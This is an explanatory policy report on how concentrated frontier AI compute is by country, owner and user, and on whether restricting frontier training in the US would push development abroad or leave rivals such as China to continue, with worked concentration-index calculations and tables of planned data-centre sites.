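# Where frontier AI compute, talent and capital are concentrated, and how fast they could move

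## What frontier training needs and why its location matters

Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, at or near the largest scale anyone attempts. Few organisations do it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that estimates the AI industry's computing power and who uses it, follows five American-owned developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, because their models compete worldwide although they run on less hardware.

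Whether governments should slow frontier AI development became a political issue in 2026. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed their letter, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A common objection is that no country can slow development alone, because the work would move abroad. The strength of that objection depends on what a training run physically needs and where those things are.

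### What a training run uses

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. At the start of training the weights are arbitrary. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, and later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The result is a file, and running that file for users is called inference.

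This repetition consumes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. AI chips are processors built for this kind of calculation, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. A single Nvidia H100 running nonstop at its rated speed would take about 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. Developers therefore link many AI chips with fast connections into a cluster that can work on one run. The chips usually sit on one campus or a few linked ones because they have to exchange results constantly.

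Chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of any chip that matches the speed of one H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates at 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. The unit leaves out other differences, such as memory and the speed of the links between chips. By January 2026, Nvidia's newer B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Some recent figures therefore use B300-equivalents, a larger unit that gives a smaller number for the same computing power.

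OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the 2025 figure to the demand of roughly 1.5 million American homes, or about 800,000 homes per gigawatt. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, the equivalent of some 700,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $35 billion. At its rated speed, that site could repeat Grok 4's training computation in about four days. Real runs fall well short of rated speed, so a few weeks is a fairer guess, but a single campus can clearly handle a run of that size.

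The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final runs. A developer that wanted to continue its work elsewhere would therefore need enough compute there for experiments as well as final runs. It would also need a company to rent that compute from, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A chip can be located in one country, owned by a firm from a second and used by a firm from a third.

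Frontier training also needs people who can design the experiments, write the training software and keep a cluster running. Their contribution is hard to measure, but falling training costs give some idea of it. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model costs about $73 today. They credit better algorithms, though faster and cheaper chips must account for a good part of the drop.

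In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) named talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors that will decide the AI contest between the US and China, and said compute was likely to be the decisive one. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before.

### The relocation argument

The objection to a restriction in one country runs like this:

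1. One country restricts frontier training on its territory.
2. The inputs can leave: the chips (or the money to buy new ones), the researchers, the capital and the know-how.
3. Developers can recombine those inputs in another country at similar quality.
4. So the restriction loses its safety benefit, because the same models appear anyway, and the country loses the economic benefit of having the industry at home.

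The US could restrict frontier AI in several ways. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sketch some possible rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. One is a temporary pause during which companies would spend all their compute on serving customers. Another would reserve something like 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, leaving about 5% for everything else. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would instead halt construction of AI data centres until national safeguards exist (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A halt on construction gives companies a reason to build their next cluster abroad, while rules about how they use compute apply to the clusters they already have and still let them earn money from customers.

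A country that restricts frontier training could lose both economic activity and the restriction's safety benefit, but the two losses require different amounts of movement. The country starts losing jobs, tax revenue and investment as soon as some people and money leave. It loses the safety benefit only if someone abroad assembles all the necessary inputs and trains a model about as capable as the one the restriction prevented. If many founders and investors left but had no computing cluster to use abroad, the country would lose money, but the dangerous model would still not be trained.

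People who make the argument also assume that developers would want to leave and that the new host would allow what the old one forbade. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a developer that spends two years rebuilding its old capacity abroad would also fall behind, because its cluster would be suited to the runs of two years earlier.

OpenAI has argued against regulation by warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts this in a sceptical survey of such claims, along with industry warnings about the flight of talent and capital. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, make a similar argument from nearly the opposite position. They want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that can outdo humanity as a whole,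 and they oppose a ban on new data centres in the US alone because American companies could "simply move ASI development abroad", to the United Arab Emirates or China for example. Their evidence is a report in *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, floated a bidding war for the company among world powers in its early days. If accurate, the report is some evidence of willingness to move, but it offers little evidence on whether a company with today's clusters could.

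Two essays from early 2026 deny that a frontier AI company could move out of the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company trying to escape American leverage would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could stop most of that with existing export controls and emergency powers over financial transactions, without asking Congress. On this view, a company's threat to leave is not credible. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* focuses more on whether those inputs could be reassembled abroad. Writing after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had prompted Europeans to talk about attracting the company, he argued that no group of Western democracies could offer comparable clusters on a comparable timetable, or capital markets as deep as America's.

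Both essays are about the US, and their reasoning does not apply to every country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, raises the concern that the UK's limited market size could make it vulnerable to regulatory flight.

American politicians who agree on little else have moved to restrict the building of AI infrastructure abroad. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards of their own. *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) reported that by late November President Donald Trump, who opposes a slowdown, was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centres abroad.

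### Relocation and rival continuation

Suppose the US caps the size of training runs, and an American developer responds by renting a cluster in the Emirates, flying its researchers out and training its next model there. This is relocation, the movement of people, machines, money or firms out of the country that restricts. Meanwhile Alibaba, which Leahy and Alfour name among the Chinese companies openly pursuing superintelligence, trains its next model in China with the staff and chips it already had. This is rival continuation, and it would happen even if no American chips or researchers moved.

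The two arguments are often combined in one slogan about the work going abroad, but the best-known official statements concern rivals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump's own refusal rests on competition with China. Proof that nobody can move a gigawatt data centre in under five years would not answer either man's argument.

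A researcher who leaves an American lab for a foreign company both relocates and strengthens a rival. The French developer Mistral came up as an example in the discussion beneath *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. Its founders and much of its staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and it hires from American labs without objection from the US government. The essay's author agreed that American staff can probably move abroad, even to foreign companies, but argued that they could not take the intellectual property with them.

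The remedies differ too. The US government has legal power over the firms, chips and bank accounts on its own soil, so it can at least try to ban relocation. It cannot order a Chinese company to stop training, but it can negotiate or withhold things China needs. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accordingly ties any American slowdown to reciprocal Chinese restraint.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A lead that large mostly makes relocation harder, because the more of the world's clusters are in the restricting country, the less spare capacity a departing developer can rent elsewhere and the more it has to build. But where a few firms control most of an input, their decisions could send much of it abroad, so a country's high share is reassuring only if the input is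 also hard to move.

If the leading country stops frontier training, whether a rival can continue depends on what it can do with the compute it already has, and how easily resources can move hardly matters. A rival with the remaining tenth of compute, a ninth of the leader's, keeps all of it when the leader stops. If that is enough to train a dangerous model, concentration in the leading country only delays the rival, by an amount that depends on how far behind it began and how fast its own compute grows.

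How much Chinese AI development depends on the US is disputed. Anthropic maintains that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by compute, and that they have stayed close to American laboratories by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in saying this. If Anthropic is right, a pause in the US would also slow China. Lifland and colleagues draw the same conclusion, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing.

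### What a host country can regulate

The location of clusters also matters to people who want to regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a founding text of compute governance, identifies four properties that make hardware convenient to regulate. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a finished model. Computing power is easy to measure and report, and a small number of actors dominate several steps of the supply chain. A state that uses these properties can better see who is developing what, and has some say over which systems get built, by whom and when.

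Most government control over compute depends on territory, because an inspector can visit a data center, and a regulator can cut its power, only where the regulator's law applies. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) start from the expectation that states hosting AI compute are better placed to impose their rules on AI systems. They took a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies rent out GPUs and sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI compute. The census covers only public cloud, so it excludes developers' private clusters.

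A country can gain leverage by hosting inference compute, even without a training cluster. Leicht argues that a country or bloc able to take 10% of the world's inference capacity offline could push up prices everywhere, and compares its position to that of oil exporters with single-digit shares of world supply. He would therefore like a sizeable minority of American developers' compute to be in allied democracies. Moving clusters there would also mean that Washington could no longer regulate them on its own soil.

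## How concentration and stickiness are measured

Parrack estimated that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, while Epoch AI's work with customs records implies about seven times as much. These estimates depend on what the analyst counts, and on whether a chip is assigned to the country where it is located or the country where its owner is based. They also don't show how hard the chips would be to move, which needs separate measures.

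### Shares, the HHI and the effective number of countries

A country's share of an input is the amount it has divided by the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The top two countries together have about 82%.

The top-two share is easy to read, but it stays the same however the two countries divide it. If the US and China had 41% each, the total would still be 82%, but an American restriction would reach far less of the world's compute. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, changes with the split. It is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30%,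 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, which has an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. One firm with the whole market would score 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms would score close to zero.

The same sum works for countries. Epoch AI's two figures leave 18% for the rest of the world, so suppose that nine other countries have 2% each:

72² + 10² + 9 × 2² = 5,184 + 100 + 36 = 5,320

With 41% each for the US and China, the index would be only 3,398.

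Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of countries, which is the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same index. If two countries each have half the compute, the HHI is 5,000 and the effective number is 2. In the example, eleven countries have some compute, but the effective number is about 1.9, so compute is slightly more concentrated than if two countries split it equally.

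The guess about nine equal countries hardly matters. If thousands of tiny holders shared the 18%, they would add almost nothing to the HHI, which would be about 5,284. If one country held all of it, that country would add 18², or 324, for a total of 5,608. Every other split falls in between, so the effective number stays between 1.78 and 1.89. (The upper HHI limit is too high if China is second, because no other country could then hold more than 10%. The most concentrated split would be 10% and 8%, which gives 5,448.) American regulators relied on the same arithmetic in an older set of merger guidelines, where the section *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares* states that missing information about small firms is not critical.

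An error in the leader's share can change the HHI more. If the true American share were 67%, the HHI would drop to about 4,650, a change twice the whole range that the unknown remainder allows.

The Department of Justice generally treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and 5,320 is almost three times that. But the threshold is a poor guide here because it is meant to identify mergers that might let firms raise prices, and American cloud companies compete with one another. They resemble a single holder only when one government makes a rule that binds them all, which is the case that matters for a restriction on training.

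The HHI is also the same whichever country restricts training. In the example, 90% of the compute would lie outside a Chinese ban on frontier training, and 28% would lie outside a US ban. The restricting country's own share is therefore the most useful single number for the relocation argument, while the HHI summarizes how the whole input is spread across countries.

### Location, owner and user

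Epoch AI's 72% follows the location rule, which credits each chip to the country where it is located. Chips can also be credited to the home country of the company that owns them. On that basis, Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep abroad and omits chips in the US that belong to anyone else.

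Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, but they can also be credited to the developer that uses them. Counted by use, OpenAI, which owns almost no chips, was probably the largest of the five American-owned developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Use is harder to estimate than ownership because companies such as Google do not publish how they divide their chips between their own laboratory and paying customers. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

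Many of these differences disappear when compute is totalled by country. Epoch AI records that SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic uses it, but both companies are American. The choice of rule matters more for China. According to Epoch AI, current US export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute outside China, and only the user rule would credit that compute to China. The term "user" is also ambiguous. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) describes American infrastructure that helps Chinese models spread. The user in that case could be the model's Chinese developer, the company running the model or the customer typing the question.

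The country a researcher or investment counts toward depends on the definition used. An analyst can assign a researcher to the country where they grew up or took a first degree (origin), did their doctorate (training) or now work (workplace). An investment can count toward the investor's home country, the country where the recipient is headquartered, or the country where the recipient spends the money.

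A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in London and rents 50,000 chips in a Norwegian data centre owned by an American cloud company. Its chief scientist grew up in India, earned her doctorate in Canada and works in the London office. An Emirati fund has just invested $1 billion in the developer, which will spend nearly all of it on running the Norwegian cluster.

| Input | Three rules and the country each one gives | | |
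|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Location: Norway | Owner: United States | User: United Kingdom |
| Chief scientist | Origin: India | Training: Canada | Workplace: United Kingdom |
| Investment | Investor's home: UAE | Recipient's headquarters: United Kingdom | Place of spending: Norway |

British and Norwegian ministers could each correctly cite this company as proof that their own country attracts AI investment.

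Which rule to use depends on what a government can do. Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far authority over companies abroad could extend American reach. It collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the US and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. It then added 48% of the 46% of world data-centre capacity outside the US to the 54% inside it, a market-research estimate, to put about 76% of capacity within American reach.

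The 54% figure is rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and if American companies ran all of it, the total would be about 93%. Including the missing data on Chinese data centres would lower the total. The figure also covers the largest data centres of every kind, not just AI chips. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the host country may object and the company may delay complying.

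In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found similar mismatches across the whole supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine recorded positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms are linked to one, while four are located in Vietnam.

A country's location share measures what a ban on training runs inside its borders would cover. If the government also restricts its companies' operations abroad, owner and user shares matter too.

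### Four measures of stickiness

An input is sticky if moving it or replacing it abroad takes a long time, costs a lot or requires a government's permission. Replacement matters as much as movement, because a developer that leaves its old chips behind and buys new ones elsewhere has still relocated.

The time to move an input runs from the decision to move it until the input, or an equivalent, works abroad. Money can cross a border in a day, but a cluster takes longer because the host needs suitable power and cooling before the chips can run. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists reliability and latency (the delay in sending data back and forth) as further constraints.

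The cost penalty is how much more it costs to get the same result abroad. If a training run costs $1 billion at home and $1.3 billion abroad, the penalty is 30%. A developer can move sooner by outbidding other tenants for a cluster that is already running, or spend less by waiting for a cheaper building, so an estimate of the time to move is of little use without a budget.

The share that moves per year is calculated from records of past moves by people and firms. If 5% of a country's researchers leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 86% remain after three years. If arrivals equal 6% each year, the country gains researchers despite the departures, so it matters whether a figure is gross or net. Past rates also come from years when few people had a strong reason to leave. A restriction would give them one, so the old rate would be closer to a minimum than to a forecast, unless the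 government also blocked departures.

A government's ability to forbid exit is a matter of degree, because bans can be evaded. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. That is only around 4% of the world total of about 15 million at the start of 2026, so it barely reduces the US share, but it is roughly a third of China's compute.

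A highly concentrated resource can still be easy to move. If 72% of the world's AI chips were in boxes in US warehouses, with no export controls, the HHI would be the same 5,320 as if they were installed in American data centres, but cargo planes could take them abroad in weeks. Hydroelectric dams, by contrast, are spread over many countries, none of which has most of them, but they cannot be moved.

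### Stocks and flows

A stock is what exists now, and a flow is what someone adds or moves during a period. In a fast-growing industry the two can give very different impressions of how secure a country's lead is.

Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace holds, the total stock grows at about the same rate, and chips less than a year old make up around 60% of it. If every new chip from now on went outside the US and no installed chip moved, the US share of the world's stock would fall from 72% to below half after five months. After a year the stock would be 2.5 times as large, and the US share would be about 29%.

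This is an extreme case because it assumes that other countries could find the buildings and electricity to run all those chips, which is doubtful. But a country can lose its share of the world's compute quite easily even when its existing clusters are nearly impossible to move. A restriction that diverts new purchases could therefore change where compute is concentrated more than one that prompts companies to ship existing hardware.

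The 72% adds up deliveries since 2022, so it describes today's stock only to the extent that the chips stayed where they arrived and still work. Some delivered chips may also not be running yet. Epoch AI's ownership figures mostly count a chip when its maker books the sale, sometimes on delivery to a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. If the typical delay were three months, about a fifth of all the chips delivered so far would not yet be running.

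### Gaps in the data

No public dataset covers every cluster, and coverage is worse in some countries than in others. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the US accounts for about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China for 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. If a dataset with those shares included all computing performance elsewhere but only half of China's, the corrected shares would be 65% for the US and 26% for China. The HHI would fall by roughly 900 points, and the US would have two and a half times China's computing performance instead of five times.

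Some of the missing information is deliberately kept secret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Legal businesses also withhold information. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed experts for their census, including people at the largest cloud companies, but nobody would say how many GPUs were in each location. They could therefore only count cloud regions with GPUs, and found 27 in China and 22 in the US. They also found that eight US regions offered the H100, then the best chip available, while no Chinese region did.

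Thresholds can distort a comparison too. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models that took more than 10²³ operations to train, and assigns each one to the country of its authors' main organisation. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as many operations. A country could therefore climb this ranking with dozens of models that cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, without ever attempting frontier training. Counts of researchers based on conference papers can also distort comparisons, because some leading staff do not publish, and funding databases tend to miss what large companies spend from their own profits.

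## Where the computing power is

Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. China is second, and estimates of the US total range from about 5 to about 14 times China's.

### By location

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled a dataset of clusters that ran between 2019 and early 2025, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models. It included only clusters that stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training, and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful cluster at the time, so the threshold rose every year. In May 2025 the US still had about 75% of the dataset's computing power and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset. Germany and Japan, which have long run large scientific supercomputers, had very little.

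The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing performance. The researchers still think its country shares are broadly right, but some kinds of cluster are much easier to find than others. Google publishes little about where it deploys its TPUs, so the dataset has few of them, even though Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. Coverage is better for the systems used in frontier training. The researchers identified about half of those behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025.

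The shares are also getting old. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even at the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, capacity in December 2026 would be about four times what it was in May 2025, so most of the AI chips now running were made after the researchers' count.

Researchers can use customs records to estimate where computing power is without finding individual clusters. Most advanced AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data centre, so their shipments are recorded even if nobody announces where they are going. Epoch AI combined these records with figures for domestic production in October 2026 to reach its estimate of 72% for the US and about 10% for China. Customs records mostly give the value of a shipment, so converting them into compute requires assumptions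 about which chips were shipped and what they cost.

The two methods have different weaknesses, and they agree on the American share to within three percentage points but less closely on China. The customs estimate deserves more weight because it is newer and is not limited to publicised clusters.

### By owner

Epoch AI estimates ownership by taking sales of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. This gives the 71% share for five American hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

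All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world stock, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. Customs data suggest 10%, and smuggling could explain most of the gap. Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of its ownership estimate, and adding its median figure for them, about 3% of the world stock, brings China to around 8%. Errors or differences in timing could account for the rest.

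American companies also run much of the compute outside the US. They operated 48% by value of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues collected, and 56% of those that press reports or companies described as being for AI. Companies from the host country operated 19% of the AI projects by value, Chinese companies operated almost none, and the researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 25%. In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American. In eight others, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, it was all Chinese.

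These figures cover $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned, and use dollars as a stand-in for computing power. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before several very large projects in the Gulf states became public. Still, a developer that left the US for one of these AI data centres would more likely than not have rented from an American company.

Ownership is less concentrated within the American industry than the 71% suggests. If Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers share the remaining 46%, the five companies contribute between about 1,150 and 1,690 points to a company-by-company HHI, depending on how the 46% divides. That is below the Department of Justice's threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Still, a regulator would need to deal with only these five companies to reach most of the world's AI compute. Among the main companies that rent compute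 to OpenAI and Anthropic, only CoreWeave, a cloud company, is outside the five.

### By user

In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan project that the US will have about 11 times as much AI compute within its borders as China at the end of 2026. The ratio falls to 8.1 to 1 when they assign compute to the country of the company that uses it.

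The ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and those chips are included in China's total only when chips are counted by user. Pilz and Khan estimate that about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies is abroad.

If Chinese companies lost their foreign rentals, American companies' lead in compute would grow from 8.1 to 1 to roughly 12 to 1. If the compute inside China is 1 unit, the US has 11. Assuming Chinese companies use everything inside China and that this is two-thirds of what they have, their total is 1.5 units. The 8.1 to 1 ratio then gives American companies about 12 units, slightly more than the US contains, which makes sense because they also use clusters abroad. Without foreign rentals, Chinese companies would have 1 unit.

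The host country could end a Chinese developer's access to the rented third, and so could Washington if the company renting out the chips is American. A Chinese rival could be sure of keeping only the chips inside China during an American pause, and in a serious dispute those might be all it had.

National totals include AI chips used to recommend videos or screen bank payments, so comparing developers gives a closer measure of compute for frontier training. Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five American developers have 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. If the American developers stopped adding compute and the Chinese developers' compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the Chinese developers would catch up in about two years from a gap of 6 to 1, or a little over three years from a gap of 18 to 1. Export controls might keep their growth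 below that rate, in which case catching up would take longer.

Parrack's nine to one lies between Pilz and Khan's two national ratios. Epoch AI's customs estimate is lower, at about seven to one, and Dan Wang uses the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Epoch AI's ratio and Pilz and Khan's eleven to one both measure compute by location, so something else must explain the difference. Some of it could come from dates, because Pilz and Khan project to the end of a year of very fast American building. Some could also come from the treatment of smuggled chips, since leaving out the third of China's compute that Epoch AI thinks was smuggled in would raise its ratio to nearly eleven to one.

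The customs estimate leaves about 18% of the world's AI compute for all countries other than the US and China combined, so a developer leaving the US would find little to rent. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million (Epoch AI's January estimate was lower, at 15 million), and these other countries had about 3.6 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. To move all of its work out of the US without going to China, it would have needed nearly half of the compute in those countries, most of which other customers were presumably already using.

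### All computing capacity

A Chinese estimate shows a much smaller gap, with 46% for the US and 21% for China, but it covers all computing capacity, not just AI chips. The non-AI capacity is probably mostly ordinary servers, which run websites, company databases and government systems. China's huge domestic internet industry needs such servers, and American export controls have concentrated on advanced AI chips.

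The two sets of figures can both be right. Suppose AI chips supply a third of all computing capacity, and the US has 72% of that third and China 10%. The Chinese estimate would then hold if the US had about 33% of the remaining capacity and China about 27%, which is plausible. Supercomputers, most of which were built for science rather than for training AI models, give some support for a more even split outside AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of a supercomputer ranking in which China had 32% of the machines, the US 25% and the European Union 21%.

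The Chinese figure is therefore a poor measure of the capacity available for frontier training. A bank's servers in Shanghai are computing capacity, but a developer could not train a leading model on them in a useful amount of time.

### The largest sites

In November 2026, Epoch AI identified SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre, replacing Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. In March 2025 the largest was the first Colossus, also in Tennessee, which had 200,000 chips, hardware costing about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. In 2019 it was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a fiftieth of the first Colossus's performance. The first Colossus is now small compared with the campuses that companies are building.

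China's sites are much smaller, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, and the plans for Colossus 2 in 2025 implied about 1.4 million. If Colossus 2 is now between those two figures, Horinger has the equivalent of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

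At its rated speed, Horinger could repeat the Grok 4 training run in one to two months. In practice it would probably take several times as long, especially if Huawei's chips are harder to use well. But a Chinese developer with the whole site could do it without foreign chips. The newest American models probably took more computation than Grok 4, and a developer would also need computing power for experiments.

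The largest known American sites are in the South and Midwest, far from most of the companies that use them. Besides Tennessee and Indiana, companies have chosen places such as Abilene in Texas, Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin and rural Louisiana. The researchers who design the models do not need to be near the chips, so a cluster abroad would not in itself force them to emigrate.

Plans for future sites are spread more widely. The table lists nine of the largest that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2025, with the power each would draw when complete. Several of the dates are guesses.

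| Planned site | Country | Main company | Power (gigawatts) | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | UAE | G42, with American partners | 5.0 | 2030 |
| Southwest South Korea | South Korea | Not listed | 3.0 | 2028 |
| Holly Ridge, Louisiana | US | Meta | 2.3 | 2030 |
| Abilene, Texas | US | Oracle, for OpenAI | 2.2 | 2027 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | US | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 1.6 | 2026 |
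| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | US | Microsoft, for OpenAI | 1.5 | 2026 |
| Neom | Saudi Arabia | DataVolt | 1.5 | 2031 |
| Gigawatt campus, France | France | Fluidstack, for Mistral | 1.0 | 2028 |
| Jamnagar | India | Reliance | 1.0 | 2027 |

The five foreign sites add up to 11.5 gigawatts and the four American ones to about 7.5, but compute may spread abroad more slowly than these totals suggest. Three of the four sites due by 2027 are American. The biggest foreign plans have the latest dates, and a plan for 2030 is easy to announce. The Emirati company G42 would build the Abu Dhabi campus, but several American companies would help run it, so it would loosen American control less than its location suggests.

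China's absence from the table is weak evidence about its plans. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because they had too little information.

### Which countries have training-grade chips

Most countries have no large AI cluster, but developers there may still be able to rent chips from a cloud company's local data centres. The Oxford census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues shows where that was possible in October 2023. They searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres near one city) in 39 countries and territories. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent Nvidia's V100, A100 or H100 chips, launched in 2017, 2020 and 2023 respectively. The census excluded Google's TPUs.

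Seventeen of the 39 countries offered at least the A100, a chip suited to training. They included the US, China, Japan, India, Israel, Singapore, Britain and several members of the European Union. Another 13, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Taiwan, offered nothing better than the V100. The last nine, including Norway, Spain and the UAE, had cloud regions with no GPUs. This distribution can change quickly, as the UAE now has one of the largest planned campuses in the world. No other country had a region from any of the six companies.

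The best chips in the census were by far the most concentrated. Lehdonvirta and colleagues did not calculate an HHI, but one can be calculated from their country table. For regions with any of the GPUs, the index is only about 1,320, equivalent to between seven and eight countries with equal shares, and China has more of these regions than the US. For regions with the A100, it rises to about 1,910. Only nine regions in the world offered the H100, eight in the US and one in the Netherlands, which gives an index of about 8,020.

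Export controls explain why China had no H100 regions, but not why almost no other country had one. The researchers suggest that new chips reach the US first because Nvidia's distribution is strongest there, and that early American demand produced economies of scale that kept later investment in the same places. If the first explanation is right, the US lead in each generation of chips should shrink as they spread to other markets, but by then a new generation will have arrived in the US.

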